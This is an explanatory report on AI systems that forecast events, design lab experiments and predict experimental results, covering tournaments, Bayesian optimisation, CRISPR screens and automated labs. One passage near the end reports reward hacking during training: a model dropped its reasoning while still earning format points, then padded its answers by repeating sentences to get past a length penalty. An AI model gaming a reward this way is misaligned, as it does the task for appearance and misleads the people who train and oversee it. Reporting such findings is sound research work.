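The software around the model, called a scaffold, guides its research. Cassi's scaffold splits the question into smaller ones, searches for information on each and filters out whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a scaffold that instead keeps a running summary with a probability estimate and revises it as the search proceeds. A scaffold's main advantage over human researchers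 is the amount of material it can cover. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board.

In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolds scored 5 to 11 points more than the same models without them. The Metaculus review equates this gain with about nine months of progress in general models. The gain probably overstates what a typical scaffold adds, because the comparison uses the best performers, some of which were lucky. But scaffolds have clearly become more important. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's own simple bots finished in the top ten.

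It is harder to measure how much training on outcomes contributes, because companies keep details of their systems private. Torchcast, whose three entries led ForecastBench's preliminary table in July, told the institute that it combines commercial models with ones it trained itself. The Metaculus review found no fine-tuned open model, including Mantic's, that had clearly surpassed the best general models. The public descriptions of Cassi's system and of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, don't mention any such training.

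Developers can also learn from outcomes without changing a model's weights. They run their system on past questions, see where it went wrong and change its instructions or sources. The advantage of doing this on a large scale is uncertain, because small developers compete so well. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots. Jeffrey Liang won the September cup, beating four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. He estimates that he spent under 150 hours and about $2,000 on his system.

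### Forecasts over years

These results give little evidence about how well AI systems make long-range forecasts. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and the shared questions in the spring 2026 tournament all resolved by May. AI systems will also readily answer questions that can't be checked for years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes how FutureSearch's system took five minutes to give a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, which is 14 years away.

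Habits that help with short forecasts may harm long ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of assuming that things will change more slowly than one expects, which is sensible over a few months but may not be over decades. Metaculus builds this assumption into its own bots by telling them in their prompt that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. A four-month test would tend to reward that advice even if it were wrong over ten years.

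Forecasts of AI progress may already show the problem. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Astral Codex Ten cites this as one of many cases in which people and AI systems underestimated the pace of AI. These cases are closely related, so they may reflect one large error rather than many separate ones.

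Old human forecasts offer little guidance. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that past forecasters often stated their predictions too vaguely to check and rarely gave probabilities. Most of the predictions also couldn't be compared with those of a simple forecasting method, so nobody could tell whether the questions had been easy.

Simulated worlds allow faster tests. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. They gave language models a report on the state of a game at turn 60, asked them to forecast later turns, and then let the computer continue the game. Nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210.

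Some increase in error is unavoidable, because the distant future is less predictable. But always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the models' worse scores at the longer ranges show that they were overconfident. Their forecasts of a civilisation's treasury were overconfident too. At the two longest ranges, the treasury fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecast about half the time, when it should have done so only 10% of the time. The test included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. A game turn also does not correspond to any fixed length of real time.

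### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as the chance of a recession if a certain party wins an election. Decision-makers often want forecasts of this kind because they need to know what will happen if they take a particular action. In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its staff told Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 that they expected gradual improvement and that a new benchmark would be ready within months.

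Conditional forecasts are also slow to test. If each condition has a 10% chance of occurring, about nine in ten questions will never be scored, so a tester would need roughly ten times as many to get the same number of scored answers as with unconditional questions.

A good conditional forecast can still mislead someone who wants to know what an action would cause. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch describes asking Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage if the United States passed a pause on training advanced AI by the end of 2026. Its estimate was 62% if a pause passed and 8% if not. It gave the pause a 1.5% chance of passing, and its explanation was that such a sudden political shift would probably follow a major shock that could also cause the damage. It did not attribute the damage to the pause itself.

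FutureSearch tries to get causal forecasts by telling its system to imagine advising the person making the decision. It uses this method only when a single decision-maker supplies the relevant background and will soon make a choice that is hard to reverse. These limits should stop the system from treating the decision as a clue about hidden events. FutureSearch says the reasoning looks as good as a skilled human adviser's, but it gives no scored test of the causal forecasts.

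A more systematic approach is to make conditional forecasts for every combination of the other factors that might matter, and compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method fails if it leaves out an important factor.

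Real outcomes can't show whether a forecast of a decision's effect was right, because only one option is taken. In the strategy game Freeciv, researchers can copy a saved game, change one thing and play both versions. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts this way. In the first trials, Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic in one experiment and added 500 gold to its treasury in another. They asked models to forecast the altered game and scored the forecasts against what happened in it. Taking the change into account improved all nine models' scores slightly, by an average of between 0.013 and 0.062.

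In a control experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, conditional wording that described no real change barely affected the score. This suggests that the models respond to the change itself, not just the phrasing. Lee and colleagues also propose replaying each game many times with different random events. They could then compare a 70% forecast with how often the event happened across the replays, which would remove most of the noise from a single outcome.

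Lee and colleagues describe the trials as demonstrations that are too small to measure causal forecasting properly. Freeciv has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow set programs, whereas real governments and competitors may respond to a decision in ways nobody has seen before.

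## How does a model learn when each answer costs a laboratory experiment?

Laboratory results are expensive, unlike the outcomes of forecasts, so a model that designs experiments usually gets only hundreds or thousands of checked answers. It has to choose its experiments well and learn a lot from each one.

Biologists and chemists often organise this work as a cycle of four stages: design, build, test and learn. For example, researchers may want a better antibody, a protein that binds to a particular target in the body. A model designs altered versions of a promising antibody. The laboratory builds them by ordering DNA that encodes each version and putting it into cells, which make the protein. The laboratory then tests how tightly each version binds, and the model learns from the measurements and designs the next batch. Researchers call this a lab-in-the-loop.

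Frey and colleagues ran such a cycle at the biotechnology company Genentech (*Lab-in-the-loop therapeutic antibody design with deep learning*, 2025). Over four rounds they designed and tested more than 1,800 antibody variants against four targets, or about 110 per target per round. For every target they found variants that bound 3 to 100 times better. This is useful to a drug developer, but we can't tell from it how much the model's choices contributed, because 1,800 variants chosen another way would probably have included some improvements too.

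### Choosing the next batch

If researchers always test the candidate that the model predicts will do best, the search can get stuck near an early success and miss something much better elsewhere, because the model's predictions are most reliable for candidates similar to those already tested. Testing near known successes is called exploitation, and testing where the model's predictions are uncertain is called exploration.

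Bayesian optimisation, a standard method in chemistry and biology, balances the two with a surrogate model and an acquisition function. The surrogate is a small statistical model that predicts the result for each untested candidate and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. The acquisition function turns these two numbers into a score for how useful it would be to test that candidate next. One of the simplest is the upper confidence bound:

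*score = predicted result + κ × uncertainty*

The researcher chooses κ (kappa). A value of zero means pure exploitation, and larger values favour exploration. Suppose that a chemist's best catalyst so far gives a yield of 60%, and that the surrogate makes these predictions for three others:

| Catalyst | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Score with κ = 0 | Score with κ = 1 | Chance of a yield above 65% |
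|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 points | 60 | 62 | 0.6% |
| B | 55% | 10 points | 55 | 65 | 16% |
| C | 40% | 10 points | 40 | 50 | 0.6% |

With κ = 0 the chemist tests A, which closely resembles catalysts already tested and will probably do about as well as they did. With κ = 1 she tests B. B will probably disappoint her, but a bad result uses up only one experiment, and she can keep B if it turns out to be the best catalyst she finds. C's predicted yield is as uncertain as B's, but it is too low for the uncertainty to make C worth testing first.

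If B yields 50%, the refitted surrogate predicts lower yields for similar catalysts, with less uncertainty, and the search moves to different ones. If B yields 68%, the search moves to catalysts similar to B. Another common acquisition function, expected improvement, scores a candidate by the average amount by which it would beat the current best, counting any shortfall as zero. B also scores highest on this function, with 2.0 points against 0.8 for A and 0.1 for C.

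Laboratories usually test many candidates at once. The 100 candidates with the highest scores may be nearly identical, so their results would largely repeat one another. A good batch therefore needs some variety as well as high scores.

### How results reach the model

A laboratory can feed its results into a surrogate, into a language model's prompt or into a language model's weights.

The long-established approach is to refit a surrogate model after each round of experiments. The surrogate works with small datasets and estimates its own uncertainty, but it usually carries over little or nothing from earlier projects.

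Most systems built around language models put the experimental results in the prompt. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gave a language model a description of a genetics experiment and added the results to its prompt after each round. The model then chose the next genes to test without a surrogate or an acquisition function. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) compares several such systems and finds that most pass on results as a full history, a written summary or the output of a tool. A language model can use knowledge from its training in the first round, when a surrogate has almost no data. Its weights don't change during the project, however, so whatever it learns is lost when the project ends unless somebody saves it.

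The system in *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) controls a robot arm that prepares solutions, and after each run it writes notes for later prompts. For example, a note might record that a solution starting at pH 7.74 needs about 8 grams of acid before the next measurement. These notes cut the robot's time to reach a target pH by 48%.

Changing the language model's weights through reinforcement learning is the least common approach, largely because experiments are slow and expensive. The reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO compares several attempts at the same task before each update. If each attempt were a project of ten rounds, with 100 tests and 14 days per round, a group of eight attempts would need 8,000 tests. The first update would come after 20 weeks, even if the laboratory ran all eight projects at the same time. Researchers who train language models this way therefore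 use archives of finished experiments.

### Do language models use the results?

A language model can choose good experiments without learning from their results, because its training data may already include information about which genes are likely to matter. BioDiscoveryAgent, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predicted relevant genes 21% better on average than Bayesian optimisation. The improvement could have come from background knowledge, experimental feedback or both.

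*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested whether an agent learns from experimental results by giving it false ones. In each of five rounds, the agent chose 128 genes and software looked up their outcomes in an archive. One version of the agent saw the true outcomes, and the other saw them shuffled among the genes. Over five datasets, Claude found about 265 relevant genes with true feedback and 270 with shuffled feedback, so it apparently ignored the results. With a small Llama model instead of Claude, the agent also did worse than the better of two classical methods on four of the five datasets.

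*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models at Owkin, a company that applies AI to biology. It used archived images of cells in which researchers had disabled about 8,000 genes, one at a time. In each of ten rounds, the agent chose 100 genes to test, looking for "hits", which are genes that affected a chosen feature of the cells, such as their texture. Across 800 simulated projects, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 29.3 hits with true feedback, 20.4 with none and 18.4 with shuffled feedback. Choosing genes at random yielded 11.0. An agent that also kept a written list of hypotheses and received more detailed measurements found 31.4.

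With the slightly older Sonnet 4.5, feedback made no significant difference. About 45% of the genes the model proposed were not on the list it had been given, and software replaced them at random. The unlisted genes were real and often belonged to the right families, so the model may have drawn sensible conclusions that it could not act on. Wainrib and colleagues caution that Sonnet 4.6 may also be better in other ways, such as its knowledge of biology.

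The agent's prompt also listed the most common opening letters in the names of successful genes, which was a useful hint because related genes often have similar names. A simple program had therefore done part of the pattern-finding before the language model received the results. The shuffled feedback would have spoiled this hint too. The experiment shows that the agent as a whole learned from feedback, but not how much the language model would have learned by itself.

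The largest test so far is Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, a Genentech study from September 2026. It uses 1,389 past CRISPR screens. CRISPR is a method of altering genes, and a screen alters many of them to see which ones affect something of interest, such as whether cells survive a drug. In each simulated project the model chose ten batches of 100 genes from about 20,000. Edwards and colleagues scored it by its enrichment factor:

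*enrichment factor = hits found / hits expected from choosing genes at random*

They removed the feedback instead of shuffling it, so the model still saw which genes it had tested but not which were hits. This is a fairer comparison, because shuffled results can mislead a model that pays attention to them. On 20 test screens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an enrichment factor of 4.71 with feedback and 4.38 without, and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 had 4.00 with and 3.65 without. All the language models tested this way did better with feedback, but it raised the enrichment factor of these two by only 8% to 10%.

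The test may understate the importance of feedback for two reasons. The screens date from after 2021, but the training data of language models released in 2026 may include the published findings, and a model that can recall the answers gains little from experimental results. Edwards and colleagues also chose only screens on which Gemini 3.1 Pro had already shown some ability to predict hits, which favours background knowledge. On a question that nobody has studied, a model would have to rely more on the results.

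### Why they learn less than they could

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, studied how language models choose experiments as well as how well they score. They tested five leading models on seven archived datasets, including proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts. On average, no version of the language models matched the best statistical method. To measure the value of background knowledge, they replaced the chemistry with abstract labels. Knowing the chemistry was worth about one extra batch of experiments on average, but the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6 batches, so it may have made no difference.

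Background knowledge sometimes made results worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand (a molecule attached to a catalyst's metal atom) that gave the best results in one dataset. They did this whether or not they reasoned before answering.

Akke and colleagues then measured how the models' beliefs changed as results came in. A rational learner cannot predict whether the next result will raise or lower its estimate, because if it could, it would already have changed the estimate. The models' estimates did change predictably. After each new batch of results, the models tended to lower their ratings of options they had rated highly and raise their ratings of options they had rated poorly, which means they had overreacted to the earlier results. The largest swing came after the first batch.

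The models also explored too little, although 92% of their written reasoning mentioned exploration. Their choices stayed closer to the candidates already listed in the prompt than almost every statistical method's choices did. When a model's reasoning expressed a stronger intention to explore, its choices were no more unusual. Removing the list of past results restored exploration, which suggests that the list itself was limiting it. Giving the models a tool that reported the surrogate's uncertainty partly helped.

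Gupta and colleagues found that models ignored results, while Akke and colleagues found that models overreacted to them. The two groups tested different models on different tasks, which may be enough to explain the difference. The findings are also compatible, because a model can revise its beliefs a lot and still learn little. If it responds to every success by testing close variations, it learns almost nothing about the other possibilities.

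A natural remedy is to combine a language model's knowledge with a statistical method for choosing how to explore. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites a study in which this combination beat both a language model alone and standard Bayesian optimisation alone on chemical reactions. In another study it cites, the combination beat Bayesian optimisation, but a language model alone sometimes did as well or better. The combination therefore looks safer, though it is not always best.

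### Learning from earlier experiments

A surrogate starts from scratch with each project, and a general language model has not been trained to choose experiments. Edwards and colleagues tried to fix both weaknesses with AssayFormer, a small neural network trained on 1,349 past CRISPR screens. It takes a description of the current screen and the results so far, and scores every gene.

The training has three stages. First, a statistical method places genes close together if they tended to be hits in the same past screens. This worked better than starting from descriptions of the genes or from other laboratory measurements. Next, the network is given part of a past screen's results and learns to predict the rest. Finally, it is trained with GRPO on whole ten-round projects. It is rewarded only for hits beyond those a version without feedback would have found, so choosing genes that are hits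 in almost every screen is not enough.

In one test screen, the network found 24 hits among its first 300 genes. The fourth batch it chose contained 11 hits when it used these results and seven when Edwards and colleagues hid them.

The table compares the main approaches on the 20 test screens. The last column gives the share of all hits that each method found after testing about 5% of the genes.

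| Method | How it uses results | Enrichment factor | Hits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBO (Bayesian optimisation) | Refits a surrogate each round | 2.59 | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Reads them in the prompt | 2.65 | 13.9% |
| AssayLLM (Qwen3.6-27B after training) | Reads them in the prompt, after training on past screens | 3.69 | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reads them in the prompt | 4.71 | 24.6% |
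| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reads them in the prompt | 4.81 | 25.2% |
| AssayFormer | Takes them as input, after training on past screens | 4.83 | 23.2% |
| Gemini for three rounds, then AssayFormer | Both | 5.67 | 27.7% |

The evidence is thin for Edwards and colleagues' conclusion that AssayFormer outperforms language models used alone. AssayFormer leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only 0.02 on the enrichment factor, and both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini found a larger share of the hits. The two measures give different rankings partly because choosing real genes that a screen never measured does not lower the enrichment factor, and AssayFormer chose such genes more often. The combined method has a clearer advantage because it comes first on both measures. Gemini's knowledge is most useful in the first few rounds, and AssayFormer improves steadily as results accumulate.

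The same study also provides one of the few tests of putting laboratory results into a language model's weights. Edwards and colleagues first trained Qwen3.6-27B to imitate the choices that the stronger GLM-5.1 had made on past screens, which raised its enrichment factor from 2.65 to 3.56. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised it to 3.69, so imitation produced nearly 90% of the gain. GRPO raised AssayFormer's enrichment factor far more, from 3.83 to 4.83. The study does not establish why, though the language model was already nearly as good as its teacher before reinforcement learning began.

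More data would probably improve AssayFormer. Its enrichment factor more than doubled as the number of training screens grew from one to 1,349, and was still rising at that point. Making the network almost 40 times larger brought little benefit. Further progress therefore seems to depend as much on how many experiments laboratories have already completed as on computing power. Nobody has yet used the method to choose genes in a live experiment, where results would also vary from one repeat to the next.

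### Six rounds in an automated laboratory

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 in a live loop with real experiments to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a many-ingredient mixture of cell contents and chemicals instead of in living cells. GPT-5 had to find cheaper recipes for the mixture that still produced plenty of a fluorescent test protein.

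GPT-5 designed each experiment as a plate with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes, with controls and calibration samples in the remaining wells. Software rejected designs that the equipment could not carry out. Robots mixed the ingredients, ran the reactions for about 20 hours and measured the fluorescence. The software returned the results to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next plates.

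| Step | Plates | Recipes | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted stock solutions to make the measurements more consistent |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change reported |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and cell extract; gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and a paper on the best earlier recipe |
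| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change reported |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Changed how they scored the designs |

The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The steps took six months in total. Smith and colleagues report testing 29,527 recipes, slightly more than the sum of the steps, while OpenAI announced more than 36,000.

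The saving is impressive, but it is hard to say how much of it GPT-5 achieved by learning from results. The biggest jump came at step 3, after people had improved the materials and given the model new tools and a paper describing the record recipe. The record came from another laboratory, so differences in materials and technique may account for part of the gap. Before it saw the paper, GPT-5 suggested several of the ingredients that had made the earlier record possible, which is some evidence of good judgement. But it drew on its background knowledge of chemistry to do so, and may not have needed the experimental results.

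The autonomous laboratory in this project was better at running many experiments together than at starting new rounds quickly, although OpenAI writes that iteration is the bottleneck in much of the life sciences and that autonomous laboratories "are built to remove that constraint". It tested thousands of recipes in each step but completed only about one step a month, although the reaction takes 20 hours. If all the plates in a step had run at the same time, the six steps would have needed five days of reaction time. The rest of the time went on other work, including obtaining new ingredients, fixing unreliable measurements, improving the cell extract and waiting for equipment. Better organisation and more machines could shorten much of this work.

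### Which steps automation can shorten

Other experiments leave less room for improvement, because biological processes take up more of their time. Twist Bioscience (2025), which sells made-to-order DNA, gives typical times for the steps in an antibody loop. The table adds times from the protein and CRISPR experiments above.

| Step | Time | What automation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Generating antibody designs | Milliseconds | Has already made the time negligible |
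| Ranking the designs | Minutes | Has already made the time negligible |
| Making the DNA | 2–4 business days | Speed up handling, but chemistry and delivery still take time |
| Producing and screening the antibodies | About 4 weeks | Reduce handling and queues, but not the time cells need to make protein |
| Running a cell-free protein reaction | 20 hours | Run more reactions at once |
| Growing cells under a drug in one CRISPR screen | 14 days | Run more cultures at once |

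At these speeds an antibody cycle takes about four and a half weeks, and four rounds take about 18 weeks. If scientists had previously needed two weeks to choose each batch, a model that chose instantly would shorten the cycle from six and a half weeks to four and a half, or by 31%. Further increases in the model's speed would save almost no time, but a more accurate model could still save time by finding a good antibody in fewer rounds.

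People also slow the cycle down. *auto-psych* (2026) argues that lab-in-the-loop systems iterate slowly because scientists have to carry out the experiments. Robots can do some of this work, including overnight. However, Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed work published up to August 2026 and concluded that self-driving laboratories have been shown to work within set limits, but not to run reliably without supervision. Even in Ginkgo's highly automated laboratory, people prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines.

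When neither robots nor better models can shorten a round, researchers can only choose how many rounds to run. A single genome-wide CRISPR screen can test all 20,000 or so genes together in 14 days. Choosing genes over ten 14-day rounds, each based on earlier results, would avoid 95% of the tests but take at least 20 weeks.

This is a poor trade-off for an ordinary screen of cells in a dish. Edwards and colleagues intend their method for experiments in which testing every gene is impractical, for example because the cells are a more realistic but more expensive model of a disease, or because the laboratory cannot take the measurement for many genes at once. Even in those experiments, three rounds of about 330 genes would take six weeks, while ten rounds of 100 would take 20. Edwards and colleagues used ten rounds of 100 for their main comparisons, so it is unclear how many hits a laboratory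 would lose with fewer, larger rounds.

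## Can a model predict an experiment's result instead of running it?

A laboratory could skip rounds of testing if it could get an experiment's result another way. Researchers have tried three substitutes. A language model can predict the result from published literature in seconds. A model can also learn from archives of past experiments, or run its experiments in a simulator. All three remove the wait, but each introduces its own errors. The literature over-represents experiments that worked, archives cover only what somebody tried, and simulators leave out part of reality.

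### Picking out the real result

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of prediction in neuroscience. Its benchmark, BrainBench, used 200 abstracts that the Journal of Neuroscience published in 2023. The researchers wrote a false version of each abstract that kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". Language models picked the real version 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for the 171 neuroscientists who took part and 50% expected from guessing.

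The models didn't answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated how surprising each version was to the model, a quantity called perplexity:

*perplexity = exp(−average log-probability that the model gives to each token)*

The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice and used the difference in perplexity between the two versions as a measure of the model's confidence. Models were right more often when the difference was larger.

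Memorization of the test papers probably does not explain the result. Luo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience publications, leaving out the test papers and all preprints, and it still beat the experts.

The test is easier than real prediction, however, because scientists write their abstracts after they know the result, and the opening sentences may emphasise whatever makes the finding seem natural. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the models combined the result with the study's background and methods, but the same drop would occur if the opening hinted at the result. Success on BrainBench also doesn't require human-like reasoning. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes models that did very well on the test after training on text in reverse order.

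### Predicting how people will respond

For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In such experiments, researchers typically show different messages to different groups and compare their answers. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a range of simulated respondents and compared the simulated groups in the same way. Its predictions of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

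A revised version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The correlation remained high for experiments that were not public before GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, which makes leakage an unlikely explanation. But Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology points out that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones.

A high correlation can hide this overestimation. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect. A researcher who only wants the best message would still choose correctly. But the number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who used the doubled predictions to plan an experiment would recruit only a quarter of the people required.

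Predictions also seem to be worse when one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of these interactions. Experiments outside surveys are harder to run, so predicting their results is more valuable. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports about 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, which observe people in real settings.

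### A harder test in the natural sciences

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, all from papers published after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and asks for the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a free explanation. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 25.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 23.1%, while GPT-5.2 scored 20.6%.

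These scores can't be compared directly with those from BrainBench, which always shows the right answer as one of two options. They may be slightly too high, since Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) are recent enough that their training data could include some of the papers. But the leaderboard has no models from 2026, and current models may do better.

The larger difference between models and people was in how well their ratings showed which predictions to trust. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore save money by skipping experiments that an expert considers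 predictable, but it would save very little by using a model that is right a quarter of the time and whose ratings don't show which predictions are right.

This seems to contradict BrainBench, where the models' confidence was informative. The two studies measured confidence differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities inside the model, and warn that asking a model in words can give less reliable judgements. Sehwag and colleagues asked in words, partly because many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. Training could also improve calibration, as it did when forecasters were rewarded with a proper scoring rule for predicting world events. Old experiments could supply similar questions, but *SciPredict* tested only general-purpose models without such training.

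The models also had trouble deciding which earlier findings were relevant. Background notes written by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but notes the models wrote themselves often lowered it.

### Which research idea will win?

AI systems can now propose hundreds of research ideas at a time, far more than anyone can test. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models to predict which of two ideas would score better on a given benchmark. They took past results from PapersWithCode, a website that ranked AI methods, and had a language model describe each method without its name, date or results. This produced 11,488 pairs, mostly about language processing, of which they used 869 for testing.

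The model sees each pair of ideas in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the better idea both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and always choosing the first idea scores zero. Qwen3-8B scored 20.1% before training and 77.1% after supervised training on the correct answers. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, without training for the task, scored 61.1%.

The main test measures forecasting only loosely, because the training and test ideas come from the same years and often from the same rankings. A model can do well by learning which kinds of method were winning at the time. Mule and colleagues also tried 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, using results from 2024 onwards. The model that scored 77.1% on the main test scored 45.7% on these pairs, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Both the field and the period changed, so it is unclear which caused the drop. On a separate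 set of 1,750 pairs that another group assembled, the best trained version scored 67.5%.

Mule and colleagues also wanted the model to explain its choices, so they trained other versions with reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model could gain or lose up to one more point depending on how well it followed the required format, which had a marked section for reasoning and a labelled answer.

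This reward led to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the trainer wanted. Partway through training, one version stopped writing any reasoning but still earned the points for format. Mule and colleagues added a penalty for responses under 600 characters, and the model then repeated three or four sentences to reach that length. Its accuracy was 72.7%, slightly higher than the 71.4% of a version that reasoned coherently, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

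With one reinforcement learning algorithm, first training the model on a small set of explanations taken from papers prevented the problem. With another, the explanations shrank until they were superficial. An explanation might be that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. The reward depended only on the final choice and the format, so it favoured good explanations only if they improved the choice. They apparently didn't, since the most accurate version gave no explanation.

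The preference for recent ideas also affected the choices themselves. On the easiest pairs, nearly all the trained versions did better when the newer idea had won. Newer methods are often better, so this shortcut works on old rankings. It would be useless for sorting ideas that an AI system has just proposed, because they are all equally new. Mule and colleagues suggest using their models to reward AI research agents, but an agent trained that way could learn to make its ideas sound recent instead of making them good.

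### Learning from old recordings

A model trained on an archive of experiments learns from real measurements, so it doesn't have to rely on what researchers chose to write up. AssayFormer, the network trained on past CRISPR screens, is one example. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 past experiments. They report that on experiments outside the training data, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 36% more closely than before training.

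A much smaller archive shows the limits of old data more clearly. In *Toward Controlling Biology with Language*, Le, Blackiston and colleagues (2026) studied xenobots, tiny swimming clusters of frog cells with no nervous system. They had 155 usable recordings, made earlier for other purposes. Each recording follows a different xenobot before and after a single electrical pulse of 1 to 327 seconds.

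Pulse length predicted whether a moving xenobot would stop, keep moving or speed up. None of the 22 moving xenobots that received a pulse of 30 seconds or less stopped within ten minutes, but 17 of the 19 that received more than 220 seconds did. Ten of the 22 sped up, but none of the 19 did. Pulse length had no detectable effect on whether a xenobot reversed its turning direction or started moving from rest, and at most a weak effect on whether it moved again after stopping.

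Le and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 look at plots of each xenobot's movement and score how well it matched each of 176 written instructions, such as an order to stop. The scores agreed well with direct measurements when the plots showed the relevant information. A language model can therefore label old recordings to answer new questions without more lab work.

With these labels, Le and colleagues trained a small model to turn an instruction into a pulse length. It chose correctly for all 26 new instructions about the three controllable behaviours, including ten phrased as negatives. The test was fairly easy, because the model in effect chose between the shortest and the longest pulse, so random guessing would be right half the time. Most of the task was understanding the instruction.

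The archive cannot even show whether a short pulse makes xenobots swim faster, because it has no recordings of xenobots that went through the same procedure without a pulse. Nobody knows how many of the 22 would have sped up anyway. Le and colleagues tried to create a comparison by marking imaginary pulses in the footage from before the real ones. A sound test would have flagged about 5% of these as having an effect, but theirs flagged 21% to 23% in each direction, because xenobots change their behaviour over tens of minutes without any stimulus. The shortest pulses could not serve as a control either, because the xenobots that received them were faster to begin with.

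The archive also contains only one strength of current and one pulse per xenobot, so it provides no evidence about weaker currents or repeated pulses. Le and colleagues have not yet tried the model's choices on new xenobots, so even its successful predictions are untested in a live experiment.

### Experiments in a simulator

Unlike an archive of past results, a simulator can produce results for experiments that nobody has run before. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, built one called SciGym from 350 published mathematical models of biological processes, such as signalling inside cells. Each model consists of equations for how molecules react, so a computer can calculate an experiment's result without a laboratory.

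SciGym gives a language model the list of molecules, with their names disguised, but not the reactions. In each of up to 20 rounds, it can change the starting amount of a molecule, receive the concentrations of all the molecules over time and write code to analyse them. Finally, it submits its own set of reactions.

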